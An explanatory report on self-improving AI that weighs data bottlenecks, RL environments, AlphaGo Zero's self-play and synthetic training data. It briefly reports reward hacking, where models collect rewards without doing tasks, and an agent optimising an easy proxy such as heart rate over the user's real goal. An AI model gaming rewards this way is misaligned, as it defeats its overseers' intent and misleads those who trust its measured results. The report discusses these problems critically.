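# Self-improving AI that gathers its own data, and what may stay illegible to it

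## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have acquired most of their abilities from material that people wrote or recorded, such as books, web pages, computer code, pictures, sound and film. This human record is large but finite, and it contains only what people have found out and set down. Developers now also let their systems produce data by solving problems that a program can check, acting in simulated settings and working for users. Researchers disagree about how far beyond the human record such data could take a system, and about whether some parts of the world yield too little usable information for any intelligence to master them.

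For example, a model could learn chess in several ways. One model could learn from chess books. It would learn to write well about chess, but its training would never test whether its advice wins games. Another could learn from the moves of several million recorded games. It would learn to predict a strong player's next move, so it would play roughly as the people in those games did, including their mistakes. A third could start with only the rules and play against itself, adjusting after each win and loss. DeepMind's AlphaZero, a successor to its self-taught Go program AlphaGo Zero, learned this way. According to Carter's *The Legibility Problem*, AlphaZero taught itself chess in under four hours in 2017 and became stronger than any other player, human or machine.

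Reed (2026), in *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence*, observes that for most tasks the internet holds descriptions, commentary and advice, but no record of the steps involved in doing them. He argues that training a model on this material is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary. He makes an exception for computer code, because the written text is the work itself. His evidence is partly anecdotal (he finds that Claude, Anthropic's model, writes persuasively about the board game Dominion but is not great at playing it), but the distinction holds without the anecdote. AlphaZero also had advantages that few kinds of work offer: short rules, a fully visible board, an indisputable result, and a game that does not change.

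### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and sample efficiency

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is first trained on text that people have written, a stage called pretraining. The model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, to make the token that actually came next more probable. For example, training on "The capital of France is Paris" makes "Paris" more probable after "The capital of France is". Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning. Because it is trained to predict what people wrote, it is also trained to predict their common errors.

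Reinforcement learning (RL) has no such target. The program must discover, by trying, which actions yield the most reward, as NUS News, the National University of Singapore's news site, explained in its account of a lecture by Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders. A reward is a number that scores the outcome, such as 1 if a piece of software passes its tests and 0 if it fails. A verifier is anything that can distinguish a good result from a bad one. For example, finding two prime numbers whose product is 8,633 takes some search, but the verifier only has to multiply 89 by 97 to confirm that they are right.

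The technical report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), in which the Chinese company Xiaomi describes a family of models with openly available weights, shows the procedure at scale. At each training step, the model makes 16 attempts at each of 1,568 tasks, about 25,000 attempts in all. Graders score the attempts, and the algorithm compares those at the same task. It then makes the choices in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse attempts less likely.

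This comparison teaches the model nothing if all 16 attempts fail or all 16 succeed, so Xiaomi's engineers discard such groups. If a model solves a task 2 percent of the time, the chance that all 16 attempts fail is 0.98 to the power of 16, or about 72 percent. With 64 attempts, it falls to about 27 percent. Barber and Denain, who gathered the views of 18 people in the industry for the newsletter of Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, found that builders of training tasks want at least one success in 64 or 128 tries. RL can't teach a model a task far beyond its present ability until training on easier tasks has brought it within reach. Pretraining therefore matters even for a system that later learns by trial, because it makes the first successes likely enough for RL to begin.

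Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* uses the example of driving. A teenager needs something like 20 hours of practice, while Waymo, the robotaxi company, needed many orders of magnitude more to train its cars. The teenager's 20 hours leave out some sixteen years of seeing, moving and crossing roads before the first lesson. The gap is still wide, and much of the later argument depends on whether better algorithms can close it.

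### How much human text there is

A 2022 forecast from Epoch AI gave the question some urgency. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) estimated how much public text exists and when training would exhaust it. Epoch later said the paper had expected developers to use up all the high-quality text by 2024, although PBS reported the date as 2026. A June 2024 revision under the same title (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) moved the likely date to 2028.

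The estimate starts with Google's index, which holds roughly 250 billion web pages. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token is about four bytes. After allowing for the uncertainty in each figure, Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the indexed web contains about 510 trillion tokens, with a 95 percent interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They then assumed that only 10 to 40 percent of this text is good enough to train on after duplicates are removed, and adjusted upwards because a model can benefit from training on the same text several times. The result was an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

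The largest training sets of the time held about 10 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4-fold a year. Villalobos and colleagues expected them to reach the size of the available stock of text between 2026 and 2032. The date also depends on a commercial choice, because developers often train a smaller model on more text than is strictly efficient to make it cheaper to run. The stock would last until 2027 if they used five times the usual ratio of text to model size, and would have run out in 2025 if they used a hundred times the usual ratio.

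These forecasts date from 2024, and the first year of their window is now nearly over. According to Data Stewards, the AI Index Report 2026 repeated the dates 2026 to 2032 and the phrase "peak data". Published training runs are also close to the projection, in which ten trillion tokens growing 2.4-fold a year would reach about 58 trillion in 2026. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reports a corpus of 45 trillion tokens in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), and Xiaomi trained its two models on 30 trillion and 48 trillion. These totals include images, and in Xiaomi's case sound, so the text alone comes to less. The largest total, 48 trillion, is about a sixth of the central estimate of the stock and nearly half of the low estimate.

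The forecast changed in 2024 because of two findings about how to use existing text. Carefully filtered web text turned out to train models better than collections of books and papers, which multiplied the estimate of good text by five. Training on the same text repeatedly did less harm than researchers had assumed, which multiplied the estimate again by two to five. Neither method can extend the supply indefinitely, but progress would not stop as soon as the text ran out. Epoch estimated that developers with a fixed stock of text could keep enlarging their models and gain the equivalent of up to a hundredfold increase in computing before the returns flattened. For progress beyond that point, Villalobos and colleagues looked to synthetic data (training material that a model generates), other media such as video, and better sample efficiency. They expected these efforts to succeed, but noted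 that synthetic data had so far helped reliably only in narrow fields such as mathematics and coding.

### What models learn from in 2026

Language models no longer learn only from what people have put on the internet. Developers still start with the human record, but then train the model further in reinforcement learning (RL) environments. Barber and Denain describe an environment as a setting where the model can act, along with tasks and a grader. One example is a software project with a bug, where the grader runs the project's tests after the model's repair. Another is a working copy of Airbnb, where the task is to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city on given dates. A single task usually costs $200 to $2,000 to build, and Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments within a year.

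*MiMo-V2.6* calls RL the "central training paradigm". Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on RL for its larger model, whose score on DeepSWE, a benchmark of software tasks, rose from 58.4 to 72.6 during that training. The smaller model's score rose from 48.7 to 65.7, at a cost of $0.9 million. Xiaomi measured these gains itself, and in software, where graders work best, but it also reports gains on office workflows, visual tasks and computer security. DeepSeek used RL differently. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it used RL to train separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, then taught a single model to imitate them all. For the successor model, it kept the same training recipe and focused on automated pipelines that write tasks and build environments. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports performance level with leading closed models on standard tests of multi-step computer work, but a remaining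 gap to much larger models on scientific tasks that require expert knowledge.

Building environments still takes people. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds them for several leading developers, told Transformer that human expertise is a major bottleneck. He sells that expertise, but Barber and Denain heard much the same from others, who said that quality control is the hard part and that models find ways to collect the reward without doing the task, which builders call reward hacking. DeepSeek's pipelines suggest that some of this labour can be automated.

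In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Tom Davidson thinks that data limits have already reduced the gains from more pretraining, and that RL has kept up the overall pace of progress. The dispute is therefore about how far RL extends beyond tasks that someone can build a grader for.

### Four kinds of self-gathered data

It helps to sort the data that a system gathers for itself by what, outside the model, can correct the model's mistakes.

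When the model writes text that nobody checks, such as a paraphrased article or an invented dialogue, nothing outside the model corrects its errors, so they pass straight into the data. Such text can still put what the model has learned into a more useful form.

When a program can check answers, a model can generate many mathematics problems, attempt them and keep only the solutions that pass. The next model then trains on solutions that are more reliable than the first model's unfiltered output. This filtering removes only the errors that the check can detect. A test suite, for example, can show that a program passes its tests, but not whether an engineer would want to maintain it.

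In simulated play, the model acts, observes the consequence and acts again, as AlphaZero did and as a model does in a copy of a website. A computer can run millions of these episodes. But the consequences follow from rules that people wrote into the simulator, and a model learns the wrong lessons from a bad one. One researcher complained to Barber and Denain that many website copies are made hastily and are too buggy to be useful.

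Observation of the physical and social world covers laboratory measurements, prototype crashes and whether customers return. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) list many signals that could serve as rewards, including heart rate, exam results and atmospheric carbon dioxide levels. Observation can correct the record, the checker and the simulator, but it has to wait for events to happen, which takes years in the case of carbon dioxide.

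The kinds overlap in practice. For example, a software task in a copied project has both a simulated setting and a checker. Researchers call data "experience" when it comes from acting and observing what happens, whether in a simulator or outside one.

### When a domain is legible

How much any of these data can teach depends on the domain. A domain is legible to a learner when it meets four conditions:

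- It leaves traces that the learner can observe.
- Something can score success.
- Its patterns are learnable with an amount of data and computing that somebody could feasibly supply.
- It holds still long enough for the learner to use what it has learned.

This list and the division of data into four kinds originate in this report. Carter uses "legibility" differently, to mean whether people can understand what AI systems discover.

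Chess meets all four conditions, but other domains fail different ones. Reed is fairly confident that no AI company has the traces that would show which of several drone designs would most help Ukraine's war effort. Good software design leaves plenty of traces but is hard to score, because many solutions pass the same tests and only some make sensible trade-offs. A well-encrypted message is visible and a correct decryption is immediately recognizable, but no feasible amount of computing will find that decryption. A pattern in share prices may be visible, measurable and simple, yet disappear once enough traders act on it.

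Legibility comes in degrees and can change. A new sensor adds traces, a better grader improves the scoring, and a more efficient algorithm can find harder patterns. Much of the disagreement is about which of these improvements are possible, and how soon.

Silver and Sutton expect agents that learn mainly from their own experience to surpass any that learn by imitating people. Davidson, writing for Forethought, argues that once AI systems automate AI research, they will devise learning algorithms that need no more data than people do, so data shortages will slow progress but not stop it. Reed holds that skill comes from practice on real problems, and that the data needed for most tasks will not exist until people use AI systems throughout the economy. A fourth position is that no AI will be able to learn some parts of the world, however capable it is and however long it practises. This position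 has no single proponent and draws on sources as varied as Friedrich Hayek's economics, James Scott's account of how states make societies legible, and the mathematics of chaos.

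## The case for learning from experience instead of the human record

Part of the case for learning from experience holds for any learner, human or machine. An archive contains answers to the questions its writers happened to ask, in the situations they were in. A learner that can act chooses its own questions and sees the consequences of its own mistakes. It can also change one thing while leaving the rest alone, and take on harder problems as it improves.

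### Choosing the question

Suppose an engineer wants to find the temperature at which a glue fails, on a scale from 0 to 1, to within 0.001. Old tests at random temperatures, each marked "held" or "failed", narrow the answer to the gap between the hottest test that held and the coolest that failed. With n tests, this gap is about 2/n wide, so a guess in the middle is off by at most about 1/n, and the engineer needs about 1,000 tests. If the engineer can choose the temperatures, they can start at 0.5, go to 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the result, and keep halving the gap. Ten tests are then enough, because 2 to the power of 10 is 1,024. An accuracy of one in a million takes about a million random tests, or 20 chosen ones.

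The saving shrinks when results are noisy, because the engineer has to repeat each test. It also depends on the problem having some structure. If the engineer is looking for one odd item in a heap of unrelated items, choosing which to test next is no faster than testing at random.

Dana Angluin proved a related result for hidden machines in *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* (1987). The machines are finite automata, which have a limited number of internal states and move from one to another with each input, as a vending machine does when someone inserts a coin or presses a button. The learner cannot see the states, but it can ask whether the machine accepts a particular sequence of inputs. It can also propose a complete model of the machine, and a teacher either confirms the model or supplies a sequence on which it is wrong. Angluin's algorithm recovers the smallest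 exact model in time polynomial in the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample. When a learner has only a fixed set of examples, finding the smallest machine that fits them is NP-hard, as E. Mark Gold had shown in 1978, and no known method does it in polynomial time.

Angluin's result depends heavily on the teacher. A lock that opens for one code in a million responds the same way to every wrong guess, and only a teacher who knows the code can give the useful counterexample. Some functions can't be learned with any feasible number of questions. Still, the result shows that letting a learner ask questions can make an intractable problem easy, even when what it has to learn stays the same.

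### Meeting one's own mistakes

A program can learn to drive from recordings of good drivers, but almost all of those recordings show a car in the middle of the lane. If the program drifts towards the kerb, the recordings hardly cover its situation, so it is more likely to make another mistake, which takes it even further from its training data.

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows how an imitator's mistakes can compound. If the imitator errs with probability ε at each step in the situations an expert visits, its expected extra cost over a task of T steps can grow as fast as εT². For example, an imitator that errs once in 1,000 steps and never recovers spends an average of about 5 steps off course in a 100-step task and about 370 in a 1,000-step task. If it recovered at once from each mistake, the averages would be 0.1 and 1.

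A year later Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell published a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The learner drives, and the expert records what they would have done in each situation the learner reached. The learner then trains on these corrections together with the older data, and drives again. With this method its extra loss is at most about uTε, where u is the most it can lose over the rest of the task from a single mistake. If u is 5 steps, the learner that errs once in 1,000 steps loses at most about half a step on the shorter task and 5 steps on the longer one. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a learner trained only on an expert's laps kept falling off the track no matter how many laps it studied. With DAgger, it stopped after 15 rounds of correction.

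The linear bound doesn't help when one mistake ruins everything, because u is then as large as T and the bound becomes quadratic again. The quadratic bound is also a worst case. Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) that imitation from recordings can avoid it under certain conditions. The main condition is that the learner can represent the expert's behaviour exactly. This fails when the expert knows something the recording leaves out, which is common in ordinary work.

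### Changing one thing at a time

Records also don't separate causes from things that merely occur together. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, half of them severely ill, and its doctors give a drug to 400 of the severe cases and 100 of the mild ones. The drug cuts deaths from 20 to 15 percent among the severe cases and from 2 to 1 percent among the mild ones. Yet 61 of the 500 patients who took it die, against 28 of the 500 who did not, because the doctors gave it mostly to severely ill patients. If the records leave out how ill each patient was, a model trained on them will associate the drug with death, and more records of the same kind will only strengthen the error.

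If the doctors choose by tossing a coin, about 8 percent of the treated patients die, compared with 11 percent of the untreated. Among 1,000 patients a gap that small could easily be luck, but a trial of several thousand would usually show it. A million records of the doctors' usual choices would still make the treatment look harmful. An agent that learns by acting has to vary its actions independently of the circumstances, because if it copied the doctors' habits it would produce the same misleading records. An experiment isn't always necessary, since a statistician who knows how ill each patient was can correct for that.

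### Problems that get harder as the learner improves

An archive's difficulty is fixed when it is compiled. The result of a game between two equal players carries one bit of information, the maximum for a win or a loss. If one player wins 99 percent of the time, the result carries only about 0.08 bits on average. Xiaomi's engineers face the same problem with tasks on which a model's 16 attempts all succeed or all fail, so they discard those tasks.

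A program that plays against itself always has an equal opponent. In *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's announcement of its self-taught Go program, Silver and Hassabis (2017) explain that the program improves a little each round, so it plays better games, which then train a stronger player. Silver and Sutton draw from this the general rule that a strong learner will soon outgrow any fixed procedure for generating data.

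### How AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go

AlphaGo, the first program to beat a world champion at Go, began by learning to predict the moves of human experts, whereas AlphaGo Zero began with random moves. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero as having two parts, a neural network and a search procedure.

The network takes a board position and produces a probability for each possible move and a value, which estimates who will win. The search then looks ahead from that position 1,600 times in about 0.4 seconds. It favours moves that have led to good values so far, and moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried. The number of times the search tries each move determines a new set of probabilities, which usually pick out much stronger moves than the network does alone.

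The program plays both sides of a game in this way, and the rules determine the winner. For every position in the game, it stores the search's probabilities, written π, and the eventual result, z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training adjusts the network's own probabilities p and value v to reduce

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is large when the network predicted the wrong winner. The second is large when its move probabilities differ from those of the search. The last penalises large weights (θ stands for all the weights), so that the network does not simply memorise games. The improved network then guides the search to better moves, and the cycle repeats.

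The search does the job that the expert does in DAgger. It corrects the network in positions that the program's own play has led to, and it can keep doing so indefinitely. As safeguards, DeepMind's researchers added random noise to the program's choices so that it would try every kind of move, and they let a new version take over generating games only if it won more than 55 percent of 400 test games against the best version so far. The best version then played 25,000 games in each round.

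AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in about three days. A person playing two games a day would need about 6,700 years to play as many. At 200 moves a game and 0.4 seconds a move, playing the games one after another would take more than 12 years, so the program must have played about 1,500 at a time. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, which had trained for several months and defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to 0. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days on 29 million games. It beat AlphaGo Master, which had beaten leading professionals 60–0 online, by 89 games to 11.

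Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to imitate people, using amateur games from an online Go server. They tested both networks on professional games. The human-trained network gave the highest probability to the professional's move in 54.3 percent of positions, compared with 49.0 percent for the self-taught network. Yet within 24 hours of training, the self-taught player was beating the human-trained one. So one model can predict people's choices better than another and still be worse at achieving what those people wanted.

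These results prove that human games were unnecessary for Go, but not that starting from them does harm. The network that imitated human games had learned from amateurs and was never trained further through self-play. AlphaGo Master is a fairer test of a human start, because it used the same algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero but began by imitating human games. Master lost heavily to Zero, but it also relied on hand-designed features of the board, so the match cannot show whether those features or the human games held it back.

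Much of AlphaGo Zero's strength came from its search, which looked ahead through possible moves. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75 percent of the time, the full program reached 5,185. Its network playing without search reached 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion in 2015. A program would lose this advantage in any field where it could not look ahead so easily.

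AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences and later came to prefer variations that were new to professionals. It understood ladders, long capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, only late in training, though human beginners learn about them early. Silver and colleagues suggest that its strategy may differ in kind from human play.

AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi, or Japanese chess. *Learning to Play*, a textbook on RL in games, reports that AlphaZero slightly outperformed AlphaGo Zero at Go, even though it no longer used the fact that a rotated Go board is equivalent to the original. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, while the conventional program Stockfish examined 70 million. AlphaZero won because it was better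 at choosing which positions to examine. The method turned out to be general, at least among board games with fixed rules and no hidden information.

### How much the human record contains

In a 2021 essay, the writer Venkatesh Rao took the Go results as a sign that people overrate their own accumulated experience. He asks the reader to imagine a stable town of 10,000 people over a century. The town accumulates a million years of human life, but everyone lives in much the same way, so he guesses that it yields about 230 years of distinct experience. He applies the same reduction to all of history and arrives at tens of thousands of human-years of distinct experience. A machine could pass that total quickly, since it can accumulate decades of experience in a week. Rao calls this "superhistory" and prefers to think of AI as having lived longer than people rather than as being more intelligent.

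His figures are guesses, and they are inconsistent. He estimates that the average person has added about five minutes of new data to the human record. Demographers think that more than 100 billion people have lived, so five minutes from each would total about a million years, at least ten times his total. His idea still holds, because a million years of data is little for a machine that can play thousands of games at once. It also fits Villalobos and colleagues' finding that most web text is not worth training on.

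But repetition is sometimes useful. A midwife learns little from a ten-thousandth birth if it goes normally, but it takes a great many similar cases to learn how often one doesn't. A large archive of dull lives also covers places and circumstances that no simulator includes. Rao predicts that somebody will soon turn job interviews into a game that a program can play against itself, and that the program will then pick surprising candidates who do remarkably well. However, no rules exist from which a program could calculate how a candidate would have done in the job, so it would have to hire people and wait to see how they did.

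### The Era of Experience

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* extends the lesson of Go to AI in general. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* connects the paper to earlier ideas. Silver did his doctorate under Sutton, whose 2019 essay on the "bitter lesson" argued that the largest advances in AI come from general methods that take advantage of more computing power, and seldom from building in human knowledge.

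Silver and Sutton divide the recent past into eras. In the era of simulation, RL programs mastered Go, StarCraft II and other closed problems with an exact score, but they could do little else. In the era of human data, language models acquired a huge range of abilities from text. Silver and Sutton think the field lost an agent's ability to discover knowledge for itself in the exchange. They propose four changes meant to combine that ability with the breadth of language models.

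Agents would learn from a continuous stream of experience, whereas a chatbot typically carries little or nothing over from one conversation to the next. A health assistant connected to a user's watch could follow their sleep and activity for months and learn which advice worked. It could also recommend something that is unpleasant now but helps later. Training a system to please the user in a single exchange doesn't reward that later benefit.

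Agents that learn from experience would act and observe beyond conversation. They could run programs, operate a computer through its screen, point a telescope or control a robotic arm in a laboratory. Some of this already happens, and much of the recent progress in coding has come from letting models run their code and observe the results.

Rewards would come from the consequences of an agent's actions, whereas at present people often judge a model's answer before anyone has acted on it. Silver and Sutton contrast an expert who assesses a cake recipe on paper with a person who eats the cake and reports how it tasted. Both are human judgements, but only the second depends on how the cake turned out. They argue that an agent trained on advance judgements cannot discover strategies that its judges fail to appreciate, a limit they call an "impenetrable ceiling". Such an agent can still surpass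 what its judges could do themselves, because people can often recognise a good solution that they could not have produced. The limit is most restrictive where good ideas look wrong until somebody tries them.

Agents would also reason in ways that people do not. Language models learn to think step by step in human language, and Silver and Sutton doubt that this is the most efficient medium for thought. They also worry that agents trained on human reasoning will inherit human mistakes. An agent trained on the reasoning of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on the reasoning of 300 years ago might have explained it by Newton's mechanics. People got past each of these ideas by making predictions and checking them. An agent could do the same by learning a world model, which predicts the results of its actions, and correcting it whenever a prediction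 turns out wrong.

The historical argument is persuasive about physics, but the advances it describes were not made from experience alone. Newton built on Kepler's laws and Galileo's experiments. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that experience and human data are not exact opposites, because people are part of an agent's environment. Their main recent example, DeepMind's theorem prover AlphaProof, started from human proofs.

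### Whether generative AI can discover anything

In a 2026 speech, Sutton went further and argued that ordinary generative AI cannot do science. According to The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he said that discovery requires a system to produce variations, evaluate them, and keep the ones that work. He sees this process in evolution, the scientific method and RL. A model trained only to resemble its examples can produce variations, but it cannot tell which of the new ones are good. Its good outputs are good because of the training material, and its novel outputs are as likely to be false as true.

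One objection is that few leading systems still fit the description. As The Decoder points out, a language model becomes part of a discovery system once developers add a proof checker, a test suite, a search procedure or RL. Sutton agrees, and lists Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, AlphaGo and AlphaProof among the systems capable of true discovery. He also lists AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, but it fits his argument less well. AlphaFold learned mainly from structures that laboratories had already measured, and it needed no trial and error in the world to predict new ones. Apparently, a system can make new discoveries from existing records if those records are regular enough.

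So the claim applies only to models that imitate and never check, and Xiaomi and DeepSeek both train their models well beyond that. The claim leaves open how far evaluation works outside games, programs and proofs.

Sutton also objects that language models stop learning when their developers release them. In *Richard Sutton*, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed him, summarises his view that models will need a new architecture to learn on the job, however large they become, and that this architecture will make the special training phase unnecessary. Patel suggested to him that a language model could instead be the foundation for learning from experience. Xiaomi's reported gains from RL on top of pretraining support Patel's suggestion for now, although Xiaomi also trains its models before releasing them.

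### Where the experience should come from

Silver and Sutton have since founded separate companies. Silver left DeepMind in January 2026 to lead Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that wants to build superintelligence by RL. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* that the company raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest first round of venture funding ever for a European company. Three of the six new cofounders had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program. Huang and Lin, partners at Sequoia Capital, which invested in the company, describe its goal in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* as a "superlearner" that discovers everything through its own experience, from basic movement to major intellectual breakthroughs, without any pretraining.

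An agent that starts from nothing will make many early mistakes and needs somewhere to make them. The earlier work of Ineffable's founders in simulated games suggests that the company will rely heavily on simulation, but this is an inference.

Sutton, who founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed, calls the industry's reliance on synthetic data "a big mistake" in the Sequoia Capital interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. His reason is what he and Javed call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains other agents. Two equally complex systems cannot hold full models of each other, so every agent must rely on rough approximations. Because an approximation that suits one part of the world will fail in another, the agent must keep learning for as long as it acts.

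Javed applies the same reasoning to simulators. To simulate useful training data for a drone that navigates by echoes, as a bat does, engineers would first have to work out how echolocation works in flight, so the drone could learn only what they already understood. Sutton adds that no program can generate correct data about what is going on in another person's mind, or even about how a particular robot's motors will wear.

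Sonya Huang, who conducted the interview with Alfred Lin, objected that several newer self-driving car companies had trained mostly in simulation and that the approach worked. Javed replied that large teams of engineers had built those simulators, watched the cars fail on real roads, corrected the simulators and tried again. Feedback from the real world had therefore reached the simulators through the engineers. Huang is still right that the approach works, since the cars do drive, but it requires a team of engineers for every new problem.

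Javed sees value in a simulator that the agent builds from its own experience and repairs when a prediction fails. This is close to the world model that Silver and Sutton proposed in 2025. The two camps therefore agree on more than the phrase "a big mistake" suggests, but they differ over who should write the simulator. Ineffable is the more radical of the two companies on pretraining. Its investors advertise that it does none, whereas Javed told Sequoia Capital that developers could do as much pretraining as they liked, provided that the model kept learning afterwards.

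This is hard to do at present. When engineers update a network on one new example at a time, it tends to lose what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The makers of the programming tool Cursor work around this by collecting examples from many users and updating the model on the whole batch, but a single user then has little influence on what it learns. Sutton believes that forgetting can be prevented. He would give each weight in the network its own learning speed, so that most weights barely change with each new example. He would also keep adding new units with random weights and retain the useful ones, a method he and his colleagues have published as continual backpropagation. Oak Lab has not yet shown that this works in a system as capable as a large language model.

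Sutton also claimed in the interview that no AI system learns a model of its world and then plans with it. MuZero, which DeepMind's Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues described in 2020, does both. Without being given the rules of Go, chess or shogi, it planned its moves with a model it had learned from play, and it matched AlphaZero in all three games. Javed immediately narrowed the claim to models built on abstractions that the agent has discovered for itself, such as "take a flight to another city" in place of millions of muscle movements, and this version is easier to defend.

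### The objection from perfect rules and a free score

Go is an unusually easy place to learn from experience. Silver and colleagues list what they gave the program: the complete rules, the legal moves in every position, a scoring method, and the shape and symmetries of the board. The rules served as a perfect simulator, so the program could run 1,600 simulations of future play before each move. It could also score finished games immediately and automatically, though the researchers had to choose the scoring method carefully because the rules people use are ambiguous when a game stops before the players have settled their boundaries. They say their approach applies most directly to games in which one side's gain is the other's loss and neither side has hidden information.

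Silver and Sutton concede that earlier RL agents never moved from closed problems with exact rewards to open-ended ones. They answer that the world is full of quantities a machine can measure, including costs, error rates, crop yields, sales and energy use. A second neural network would turn a user's goal into a combination of these quantities. For someone who wants to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked. The user would occasionally say how satisfied they were, and the network would adjust the combination, so a small amount of human judgement could guide a large amount of learning.

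This answers part of the objection about the score. Many fields outside games have measurable rewards, but each reward is a proxy for something people care about more, and a capable agent will find the easiest way to improve the measurement. For example, exercise lowers a person's resting heart rate, but so do some drugs and heart conditions. The user's feedback can correct only what the user notices, so the agent is still partly held to the human limits that Silver and Sutton wanted to remove.

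The objection about the rules is harder to meet. At 25,000 games a round, AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games amount to 196 rounds of playing and improving. A health company with a million users could collect 4.9 million monthly results in about five months, but each round has to wait for the results of the one before. If advice takes a month to show its effect, 196 rounds take more than 16 years. Better algorithms might need fewer rounds, and an agent with a good world model could compare courses of action before trying any of them. But a health agent would first have to learn that model from patients, whereas MuZero could learn its model from as many real games as its computers could play.

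## What happens when language models train on data they make themselves

AlphaGo Zero could learn from its own games because the rules decided who had won. A language model that writes its own training text usually has no such referee, and a theorem suggests that the exercise should be pointless. The data-processing inequality says that processing data cannot add information about where the data came from. Let W be some fact about the world, X the text that records it, and Y anything a computer produces from X. Then

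I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

where I, the mutual information, measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. For example, if no document gives any clue to the depth of a certain lake, a model that has read every document can write a million sentences about the lake without getting closer to its depth. Yet models that train on their own output often improve.

### Two ways around the inequality

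The inequality assumes that Y depends on the world only through X. This assumption fails once someone checks the model's output against another source. If a surveyor measures the lake's depth with a weighted line and discards every sentence that gives the wrong depth, the remaining sentences contain information from the lake itself.

This doesn't explain progress in mathematics. A program that checks proofs follows fixed rules, so in the sense of the inequality it adds no information beyond the axioms. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, resolve this by no longer assuming that the learner has unlimited computing power. A learner without limits could work out perfect play immediately from the rules of chess, so AlphaZero's games would teach it nothing. Any real learner has to do the computation or learn from the results of someone else's. For example, the number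 8,633 already determines its factors, but someone told that they are 89 and 97 still saves the work of finding them.

Finzi and colleagues call the learnable part of a dataset its epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity". They imagine a learner with a fixed computing budget that looks for the shortest description of the data, made up of a model and whatever the model fails to predict. Epiplexity is the length of that model in bits, and the unpredictable remainder is the time-bounded entropy. Random digits have high entropy and almost no epiplexity. One can roughly estimate epiplexity by adding up how far a model's prediction error was above its final level throughout training. The total is small if the model learns the data at once or never makes progress, and large if it keeps improving.

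The researchers tested the idea on cellular automata, rows of cells that each hold 0 or 1. A fixed rule computes each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. They generated random rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times, and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. Rule 15 produces a simple repeating pattern, which the models learned almost immediately. Rule 30 produces rows that were effectively random to the models, which made no progress. Rule 54 produces complex but partly regular behaviour, and the models kept improving as they trained. The three rules are almost identical and take the same amount of computation to run, but only rule 54 gave the models much to learn.

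Even the order of the data affects what a model learns. When Finzi and colleagues put the final board of a chess game before its moves, the games were harder for the models to predict, but the models learned more structure from them, presumably because they had to infer how the position had arisen.

Epiplexity measures how much structure a model absorbs, but Finzi and colleagues warn that this structure may not help with a particular task. Computation can reveal only what the data and the rules already determine, such as the consequences of a set of axioms. It cannot reveal the depth of a lake if the data and the rules don't determine it.

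### The generation-verification gap

Most self-training is a repeated cycle of generating answers, filtering them with a verifier and training on those that pass. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how much the verifier contributes with the generation-verification gap:

gap(f, g) = J(f filtered by g) − J(f)

Here f is the model that produces the answers, g is the verifier, and J is the average quality of the answers. If the gap is zero, the filtered answers are no better than the unfiltered ones, so training on them doesn't improve the model.

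Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 right, and a verifier accepts 90 percent of the right answers, or 180. If it also accepts 10 percent of the wrong answers, it keeps 80 of them, so 69 percent of the kept answers are right. The gap between that and the model's original 20 percent accuracy is 49 points. If the verifier accepts 40 percent of the wrong answers, it keeps 320 of them, only 36 percent of the kept answers are right, and the gap falls to 16 points. If it accepts 90 percent of the wrong answers, the gap is zero.

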